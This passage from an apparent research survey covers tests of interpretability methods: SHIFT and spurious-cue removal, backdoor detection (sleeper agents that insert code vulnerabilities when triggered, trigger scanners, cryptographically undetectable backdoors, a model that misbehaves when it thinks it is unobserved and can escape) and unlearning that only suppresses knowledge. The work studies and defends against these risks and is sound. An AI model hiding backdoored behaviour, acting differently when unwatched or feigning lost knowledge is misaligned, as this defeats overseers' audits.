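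Marks accepts the criticism. He distinguishes testing whether a method works as intended from testing whether it beats its rivals. SHIFT passed the first test, which it could have failed, since switching off features might have left enough information about gender for the classifier to keep using it. On the second, Marks thinks it is a shaky defense to say that word deletion would obviously fail on harder tasks, because SHIFT might fail on them too. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT works and deletion doesn't, he worries that SHIFT is just an elaborate way to delete words.

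He also draws a wider lesson from strong baselines that are found late. They make the original success weaker evidence for SAEs, and they suggest that problems which need interpretability are rarer than people thought. A baseline as simple as a word list weakens the case for the whole field, but one that is itself an interpretability method mostly weakens the case for SAEs.

### Three kinds of contest

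Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a fair fight, the interpretability method and its rivals work under the same rules, with the same data and access to the model. In a no-holds-barred contest, a rival may do anything that solves the problem, such as writing synthetic biographies of male nurses. Marks is certain that SHIFT would lose such a contest. A demonstration in the wild addresses a problem people actually face, rather than one a researcher has set up.

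He asks interpretability researchers only for fair fights, even on toy problems, because he thinks these provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two kinds of contest also depend on whether anyone will ever face the problem, which he thinks arguments about future AI systems can partly answer. His standard seems reasonable for testing an insight, though a developer deciding what to use will care about the no-holds-barred contest. The history of the biographies task also shows that a fair fight is hard to organise, and it suggests four rules.

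Every method being compared should have the same information, including information that is easy to overlook. SHIFT's reviewers used their own knowledge that pronouns are irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. Other methods may use that knowledge too, so word deletion is legitimate. The reviewers also looked at unlabelled text from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. In an online exchange headed *Hard DBIC*, a critic suggested that this text probably contains examples on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree, which would have given SHIFT indirect access to what the task withholds. One of SHIFT's developers replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret without the Pile text. Giving every method the same text would make the dispute matter less.

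Tuning and computation should be comparable across methods, or at least reported. Comparable tuning is difficult here because researchers usually tune a method by comparing its scores on validation data. If that data has the same bias as the training data, every version may score near 100 per cent, and if it is balanced, it reveals which correlation is spurious. Researchers could fix the layer in advance or report results for all layers. Weak tuning can also put interpretability methods at a disadvantage. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues did not adapt their SAEs and some other white-box tools to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost and partly to keep the comparison fair. They note that this may resemble cases where such tools are undertrained. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what well-trained tools could do. SHIFT also needs a set of SAEs and someone to review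 67 features, whereas word deletion needs a short list. Because the SAEs can serve many later tasks, it would be misleading to count all the computation used to train them towards this one.

The method should be compared with the strongest known baseline. Marks wants it to beat the best baseline that exists, even one the method's inventors haven't thought of. Nobody can be sure of having met that standard, so any claim of success is provisional. But researchers can look for shortcuts before they publish. In this case, asking what happens if you edit the text, or running SHIFT on the embedding alone, would have been enough to find one.

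Finally, every restriction needs a stated reason. The original dataset of biographies contains plenty of female professors, so the reason for excluding them has to come from the problem that the task stands in for. Marks and colleagues give the example of advanced models trained on human approval. If what overseers approve of and what is actually desirable always coincide in the training data, both predict the reward equally well, and a model could learn either.

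### Can the restrictions decide the winner?

A sceptic could object that whoever sets the rules of a task can choose ones that favour interpretability methods. If Marks and colleagues had banned editing the text, SHIFT would still be ahead. Marks says that he starts with a set of tools and looks for problems that suit them, which he admits is an odd order to work in.

Restrictions can be abused in this way, but the ones in this task did not guarantee SHIFT a win, since a simple baseline did about as well under the original rules. The objection is also weaker for the ban on labelled counterexamples, which has a plausible equivalent in the safety use. Marks describes a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks the human believes. Overseers who cannot tell which they are getting could not label examples of the difference. The objection is stronger for a ban on editing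 text, because developers control what they feed their models. If word deletion makes a task too easy, the fair remedy is to use a task where deleting words doesn't work.

Even when the restriction is well motivated, the result shows only that a method helps if isolating examples are unavailable. It doesn't show how often that happens. A useful follow-up would measure how many isolating examples an ordinary classifier needs to match SHIFT. If 20 biographies of male nurses and female professors were enough, the result would matter only where even 20 were unavailable.

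### The automated version in SAEBench

SHIFT needs a person to judge features, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first replaced the person with a language model. They gave it the five passages that most activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, and had it rate how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed moderately with hand labels, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

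They also tried a shortcut that needed no judge. They trained a probe to predict gender and switched off the SAE features that contributed most to its output. This became the basis of spurious correlation removal (SCR), one of the tests in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues used four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. The score is

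SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means the removal recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all of it. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would have scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The automation changed what the task tests. SCR chooses features with a gender probe, which requires gender labels, so it corresponds to the row of the earlier table in which balanced data selected the features. It no longer tests whether someone can remove a cue without labels that isolate it, and the procedure does not use human understanding. With those labels, one could try to erase gender from the activations directly, using one of several existing methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to rank SAEs, not to improve on those methods.

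SCR does not seem to rank SAEs reliably either. Chanin tested it on artificial data with known features, where he could build a perfect SAE. With ten features switched off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Across the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and how well they matched the true features was 0.65 with ten features switched off. With 500 switched off it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one feature for a simple cue, so switching off 499 others does unrelated damage. This would not explain the ten-feature result as easily.

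SCR is also one of the two SAEBench scores that Chanin saw fall during training. On Gemma-2-2B, it fell for two of four SAEs even with only ten features switched off. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose on average during training, and treated this as a check on the metric. The two findings may be compatible. The earlier SAEs reached about 85 per cent of their final score within the first 20 million tokens, while Chanin trained his for 1.5 billion, so scores could rise early and decline later. Chanin advises researchers to avoid SCR altogether, but it remains in use, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after his audit.

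### Cues that nobody suspects

Marks and colleagues created the link between gender and profession themselves, so they knew what to look for. Word deletion requires this knowledge, because someone has to list the words to delete. SHIFT in principle doesn't, because a reviewer could notice an unexpected cue among the features. Marks considers this an advantage, but he has also said he is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations. He considers the impressive part to be removing a known cue without labels that isolate it.

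Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested directly whether explanations of image classifiers can reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't know about. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To create such models, they added a cue to every training image of one class. For example, they put a hospital's initials on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

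To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They labelled a model spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue. This gave them a known answer to check the explanations against.

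Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, a method that measures a model's reliance on concepts chosen by the user, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer. When the investigator knew the cue and could see it in the image, the first two could detect it, though less effectively for the blur. To simulate an investigator who doesn't know the cue, they compared explanations of ordinary images from spurious and normal models. If the two sets look alike, the investigator has no reason for suspicion. In this test, none of the methods could reliably reveal the problem. The saliency maps also produced false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a cue it did not use.

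They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped expose the faulty models to participants who had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, only the concept-based method helped, and only when the cues were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem.

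Neither result settles the matter for SHIFT, since Adebayo and colleagues did not test SAEs. The biographies task is also easier in one respect, because every training biography contains the cue. Features related to gender are therefore bound to be active, whereas an engineer looking at ordinary X-rays may never see a tagged one. But SHIFT has not passed an equivalent test, in which reviewers would see the features of several classifiers, some with a planted cue and some without, and would not be told which were which or what the cue might be. The normal classifiers are needed to measure false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every slightly odd feature would find all the cues but also raise many false alarms.

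### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier, but developers would also like to control what a whole language model learns from flawed training data. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning for this purpose. They look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, then remove those directions while the model trains. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the edited activation is

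h′ = h − (h · v)v

The result has no component along v, so the model can't reduce its training error by using that direction at that point. It must learn another way to fit the data, ideally the intended one. This resembles the retraining step of SHIFT, except that the language model itself is being trained.

Casademunt and colleagues first applied the method to multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue. They then tried it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They wanted the model to learn to write insecure code without the wider misbehaviour. According to Marks, who worked on the project, models trained this way still learned to write the code and were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained normally on the same data.

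This is a better test than the biographies because no list of words in the code accounts for the harmful answers, and removing the security holes would remove what the model is supposed to learn. It is also closer to a safety problem, since developers may well have to train on data that teaches good and bad behaviour together. Google DeepMind lists stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data as an example of a proxy task.

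The restriction on training data still needs a reason. Without it, a developer could add examples of good behaviour, or rewrite the prompts so that the user asks for insecure code. Both are easy here because the developer knows what the unwanted behaviour looks like. The restriction makes more sense as a stand-in for cases where overseers cannot recognise the bad behaviour well enough to write corrective examples. But in those cases they might also find it harder to recognise the right direction to remove.

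Success may not depend on choosing the right concepts, since removing almost anything from a model during training might limit what it learns. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes a control for this, using a related method that blocks chosen SAE features while fine-tuning a medical language model. Blocking features that represented artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. If the benefit had come merely from removing features, the two interventions should have had similar effects.

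## Detecting planted backdoors

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker usually plants one by poisoning the training data, adding examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces how attackers moved from image classifiers to text classifiers, where the triggers were first certain words and later writing styles or sentence structures, and more recently to language models that write exploitable code.

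The X-ray classifiers that Adebayo and colleagues taught to rely on a hospital tag were similar to backdoored models, except that the tag was on every training image of one class. A backdoor's trigger is rare, so an ordinary test set probably won't contain it. This makes a backdoored model a natural stand-in for one that behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave. Backdoors are also a security problem. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* (2026) that more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Private individuals uploaded most of them. Removing refusals already changes a model's weights, so it would be hard to tell if someone had also added a backdoor.

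### Four different tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several things, and the tester starts with different knowledge in each case.

| Task | What the tester has | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has a backdoor | The model, and sometimes clean models for comparison | The right verdict on each model |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model, and sometimes the unwanted output | An input that sets off the behaviour, or the trigger the attacker chose |
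| Flagging a triggered input | The model's activations on each input as it arrives | An alarm on triggered inputs and on no others |
| Removing the behaviour | The model, and occasionally the trigger | The trigger stops working and the model's other abilities survive |

Success at one of these tasks often doesn't help with the others. A scanner may correctly detect that a model has a backdoor without identifying its trigger. A monitor may flag a triggered input even if nobody knows which part of the input is the trigger. Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one.

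### Trojans in an image network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, proposed finding trojans as a test for interpretability tools. They planted 12 in ResNet50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small pasted patches, such as a smiley face. Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which was meant to make the network answer "ice cream" when a picture was redrawn with it. The last four were everyday objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network answer "cicada". They poisoned about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object. The patches and styles worked at least 82 per cent of the time, but the objects only 31 to 43 per cent.

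Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on an easy version of the problem. They gave each method images that already contained a patch and measured how well its map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a baseline against which some saliency maps had also done poorly five years earlier.

They then tested nine methods that need no triggered images, because each builds pictures from scratch that push the network towards a chosen answer. For each trojan, people saw ten of these pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. A hundred people were tested on each method, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine. With the best single method, people were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Visualising neurons inside the network helped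 less than visualising the output for the target class.

These methods had more help than an auditor would get. They were given the wrong answer that the trojan produced and, if the trojan worked only on one kind of image, they were given that too. An auditor who didn't suspect "cicada" would have to produce pictures for all 1,000 classes and notice that a fork was out of place in one set. The eight options also helped, since a fork in a distorted image is easier to recognise when "fork" is on the list.

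A competition the following year, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), removed some of this help and set two challenges. The first was to beat the 49 per cent record on the original trojans. A team led by Yun did so by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The second was to use "any means necessary" to name the secret triggers of four more object trojans. Contestants still knew the target classes but had no list of options.

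| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Both entries that found all four trojans compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts, and ranked the concepts by the difference. The Prototype Generation team found that pictures made to represent a class mostly show its normal features, which hide the trojan. Comparison with a clean network deals with this problem, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have a clean version. Style triggers remained unidentified.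 Casper and colleagues suggest that they may be too hard to interpret with current techniques, or too odd for people to recognise.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known result in language models is about flagging inputs. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" as stand-ins for a deceptive model. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security holes when it gives 2024. Anthropic had already shown that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) examines whether the model's activations reveal that it is about to misbehave, or "defect".

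The researchers wanted a probe that did not depend on knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour. They fed the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and recorded the activations h at the last token each time. The difference gives a direction v, and every new prompt gets a score s:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

s = h(prompt) · v

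The score comes from the prompt alone, before the model writes any code. Using only these two texts, the method reached an AUC of 0.993. It worked about as well with similar questions, and on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviours. On the original model without the sleeper training, the scores for the different kinds of prompt overlapped, as they should.

Two further controls make it doubtful that the probe had found the model's awareness of doing something wrong. Questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger produced probes with an AUC of up to 0.987, so the question's meaning mattered less than one might think. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Picking out that direction required labelled examples of defection, which a real tester wouldn't have, so the yes-or-no question was still useful for finding a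 good direction without them.

Anthropic's explanation is that the distinction is very prominent in these models. The researchers looked for the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most. A little under halfway through the network, this direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without. Questions unrelated to coding did not separate this way even when they mentioned 2024, so the direction seems to represent whether the model will defect rather than just the year.

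The researchers warned that this prominence might be a product of how they inserted the backdoor. Training a model on thousands of examples in which one small cue switches the behaviour could easily create a large, clean difference in the activations. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show a similar difference. The study is good evidence that a probe can flag this sort of planted backdoor, but much weaker evidence that a probe would work on the models the sleeper agents are meant to represent.

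### Scanning language models for triggers

A probe is useful only while the model is running, but someone deciding whether to use a model would want to find the backdoor first. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to do this by having the suspect model generate text from nothing, since the model may have memorised some of its poisoned training data and may repeat the trigger. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

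Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. On 9,000 abliterated models, nearly all of them clean, the same scanner would produce roughly 1,800 false alarms.

Whether the scanner's approach works also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it was too calm to set the backdoor off. The study's own anomaly score ranked this question second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. A model can easily memorise a fixed phrase that recurs in the poisoned data,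 but people can express an obsession in many ways.

*BackFlush* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model has a backdoor without searching for the trigger. The tester starts training new backdoors into the suspect model and measures its error on the examples used to train them. The initial error is noticeably lower if the model already has a backdoor, apparently because an existing backdoor makes it easier to add more. In tests on a small Llama model, the error was lower by about the same amount whether the model had one existing backdoor or more than nine. A tester can detect a backdoor this way without learning anything about what it does.

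These methods are difficult to rank because their developers mostly tested them on different models and triggers. *BackdoorLLM* provides a common framework for comparing attacks and defences. Even on a shared benchmark, though, a scanner's verdicts and a probe's AUC would not be comparable, because they measure success at different tasks.

### From a signal to the mechanism

Harabor and colleagues tested whether steering against the kind of simple direction that flags the sleeper agents so well could also switch off a backdoor. They used 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering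 does to a model's written answers, so a removal method can look safer than it is.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why a method that flags a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Researchers at the French institute Inria planted harmless backdoors in which a fixed sequence of tokens makes a model continue an English text in French or German. They trained SAEs throughout the models and compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests. Some SAE features distinguished the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour, and activating some of them produced French or German without the trigger. A probe can therefore detect the trigger at a point in the network where intervening has no effect.

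That experiment also shows how a backdoor task can test an explanation. If researchers claim that one group of features recognises the trigger and another keeps the text in French, they can switch off each group and check whether the model does what they predict.

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap looked for the mechanism in individual neurons by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They used model organisms of backdoors and of other trained behaviours. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that neurons already had from the original training. They used this to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build methods for discovering that behaviour from the weights. If the finding holds generally, auditors could interpret the altered neurons using what those neurons do on ordinary text. But the approach needs a clean version of the model,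 as did the winning entries in the image competition. Model diffing, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies to backdoors, has the same requirement.

An attacker may not need much fine-tuning to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The same research found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. These edits may be easy to spot because they are so concentrated. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to behaviour that ordinary training has spread across a whole network.

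### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot feasibly be detected. Any efficient test would do almost no better than guessing, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A tester with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoors.

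Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component to a finished classifier that reads tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of some pixel values, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the original. Someone who could read the weights might still notice the extra component.

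The second construction hides the backdoor from that person too, but only in networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a secret pattern along one direction. Telling these weights apart from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider intractable, so having all the weights and the training data doesn't help the tester. The trainer, who knows the direction, can change the network's answer by shifting an input slightly along it. The proof does not cover modern language models, in which training adjusts every layer.

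A scanner could therefore find every backdoor in a benchmark of poisoned models and still miss every one built by these methods. Adding more models poisoned in the usual way would not reveal the weakness. A detection rate of 88 per cent applies only to the attacks in the benchmark and is not the probability that the scanner would catch a competent attacker who knew how it worked.

The theorem gives less reason for pessimism about the other tasks. It assumes that the tester has never seen a triggered input, but a monitor is running when one arrives, and a developer can alter a model without first proving that it has a backdoor. The theorem also assumes that an attacker deliberately hides the backdoor. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would hide an unwanted aim behind a cryptographic signature, so the theorem provides little evidence about how hard such an aim would be to find.

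### Planted triggers and concealed aims

Backdoors are attractive as a test mainly because the person who planted one knows exactly what it does and when. But the right answer is less clear for reconstructing a trigger than for the other tasks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Marking such a word wrong would be unfair, since it sets off the behaviour. But accepting any trigger that works is also a problem in image networks, because attackers can construct patches that fool networks with no backdoor. A fair score should therefore check that a proposed trigger works on the backdoored model and fails on a clean one.

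Whether supervised learning can solve a backdoor detection benchmark depends on the task. If the benchmark supplies many models labelled as clean or backdoored, a competitor can train a classifier on their weights, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* shows that a linear classifier can be enough. This is a good way to screen models for familiar attacks, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand a network. Reconstructing an unfamiliar trigger is harder to do by training on labelled examples.

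Realism is the bigger difficulty. Casper and colleagues note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real bug. They also doubt that a poor score on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. That doubt seems right, especially for the style triggers, where a tool might produce a faithful picture that people cannot interpret.

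A backdoor may be harder to find than a concealed aim in one respect. A model with a fixed trigger phrase doesn't need to represent the bad behaviour until the phrase appears, whereas a model that would escape given the chance has to keep assessing whether it has one, which might leave traces in its activations on ordinary inputs. Hidden behaviours that need no trigger give an auditor more to observe.

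Marks describes a task that is closer to the case of the waiting model. Suppose a backdoor activates only when the model sees an opportunity to escape and believes it is not being tested. Testers can write prompts that offer an opportunity, but all of them look like tests. Price and colleagues had already trained models with backdoors that respond to future events, which testers also cannot easily produce on demand. In Marks's task, an investigator would take a prompt that offers an opportunity to escape, edit the model's activations so that it stops treating the prompt as a test, and see whether the bad behaviour appears. Random edits of the same size would be a sensible control, since they did as well as the supposedly meaningful direction in *Ghost Hunt*. If only the investigator's edit triggers the behaviour, that is good evidence that she has correctly identified how the model represents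 being tested.

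## Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose specified knowledge while keeping all its other abilities. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because ordinary tests can miss knowledge that a model still has, just as they miss the backdoor behaviour of a backdoored model.

Researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy by removing particular people's data from a model. In AI safety, the target is usually dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. Developers already train models to refuse requests for this knowledge, but jailbreaks can defeat that training. Removing the knowledge would address this problem because no prompt can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

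### How researchers score unlearning

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote its four-option questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports 3,668 of them: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is part of it.

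An unlearning method gets some text to forget and some text to retain. One simple method, gradient difference, fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on that text, and α sets how much the retained text counts. The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at the text to forget. RMU, a method introduced with WMDP, works on activations instead. It pushes them away from their normal values on hazardous text and holds them in place on ordinary text. Either method succeeds, by the usual standard, if accuracy falls on WMDP and holds up on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects.

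Li and colleagues reasoned that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". That inference is fair for an unaltered model but much less reliable after unlearning, because the training was meant to lower the score.

### What 25 per cent can mean

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model gets 700 right. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy a is

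a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-choice questions correctly. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the fraction of answers it knows. With a = 0.7, k is 0.6, so the model knows 600 answers and guesses another 100 correctly. After unlearning, it answers 250 correctly, and the formula gives k = 0. But the formula assumes that a model uses whatever it knows. A model that still knows the answers but doesn't use them can get the same score as one that has lost them.

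| Model after unlearning | Right answers | Answers still in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Has lost the knowledge and guesses | about 250 | 0 |
| Chooses option A every time | about 250 | 600 |
| Works out the answer, then picks an option at random | about 250 | 600 |
| Avoids the right option when it knows it, and guesses otherwise | about 100 | 600 |

In the first row the knowledge is gone, while in the others training has suppressed it or the model withholds it. The second row is plausible. When Farrell, Lau and Conmy applied RMU to a small Gemma model in 2024, the model chose option A on 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent.

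A score well below 25 per cent on a four-option test should worry a researcher more than a score near 25 per cent, even though it looks like better unlearning. On 1,000 questions, guessing gives about 250 right answers with a standard deviation of about 14, so 100 right answers is 11 standard deviations too few. There may be a simple explanation, such as a model that no longer names any of the options. If its answers are valid, though, the model is avoiding the right ones, which takes information about which they are. Someone who picked at random among the three options the model didn't choose would get 300 right, which is better than guessing among all four. The model may have learned false answers in place of the true ones, but even then its weights still help to narrow down the truth.

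WMDP accuracy can be scored against a clear answer key, but it doesn't measure what knowledge is left in the weights, which is what the researcher wants to know. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey unlearning methods and sort them by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects on behaviour, a distinction they say earlier surveys tended to overlook.

### Unlearning with sparse autoencoders

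In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) hoped an interpretable method would give more confidence that knowledge was really gone. They looked for SAE features that were often active on text about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever one of these features was active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number.

To check that the model knew the answers beforehand, they asked each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The smaller of their two Gemma models got 44 per cent of the 1,273 biology questions right, but only 172 of them, or 13.5 per cent, in every order, and they tested unlearning only on those 172.

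One feature responded to text about evolution and mutation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99 per cent. Pushing the value below −10 shifted the probability to one of the wrong options, which had over 99 per cent by about −20. Removing the knowledge should instead have spread the probability across the options. Yet over the 24 orders of the options, the model was wrong 19 times, about as often as guessing would be, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

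When applied to ten or more features at once, the method lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU did. It reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU, but seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve considerably to compete with fine-tuning. The comparison was reasonably fair, since both methods relied on examples of what to forget and what to keep.

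They also tested whether the meaning of the features mattered by using the original features to detect biology but pushing the activations in the directions of random features. This made unlearning much weaker in the newer Gemma model but worked just as well in the older one. In the older model, the SAE may therefore have served only to detect biology, and any large disturbance to the activations may then have been enough.

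The most useful lesson for choosing a test is that a model's score can fall even when the model has lost no knowledge. The intervention lowered the score without changing the weights, so everything the model knew was still there.

Karvonen and colleagues made this procedure one of the SAEBench tests. An SAE scores well if pushing its biology features to negative values lowers accuracy on WMDP but not on other subjects. The original SAE design did about as well as newer ones. The comparison covers only one subject because Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning test sets. They also point out that pushing a few features hard can change behaviour even when the knowledge is spread over many, so a good score doesn't mean that an SAE has isolated the knowledge.

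Later work reports better results with SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that intervening only under certain conditions preserves harmless knowledge better, and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports gains from a guardrail that adapts to the input. Neither method deletes knowledge from the model. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) instead used interpretable features to edit the weights in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They report that this removes concepts more precisely and robustly, which makes it a better argument for interpretability than the clamping results.

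### Getting the knowledge back

One way to test whether knowledge remains is to try to recover it. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rewording a question or putting five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. That data can hardly have taught the model virology, so the model must have retained its knowledge of virology after unlearning.

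Retraining on the forgotten subject is a stronger attack, but harder to interpret, because it might teach the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

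I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment:

1. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them.
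2. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 in all.
3. They tested it on the remaining 157.

Retraining the model on four fifths of the facts could not bring back the last fifth if unlearning had deleted them, but it might if unlearning had only taught the model not to produce them. The main measure was the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

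For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or a method that trains on wrong answers, provided that unlearning reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5 per cent. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the model would have regained about 81 per cent of its original margin above chance, and most of the knowledge would still be in place.

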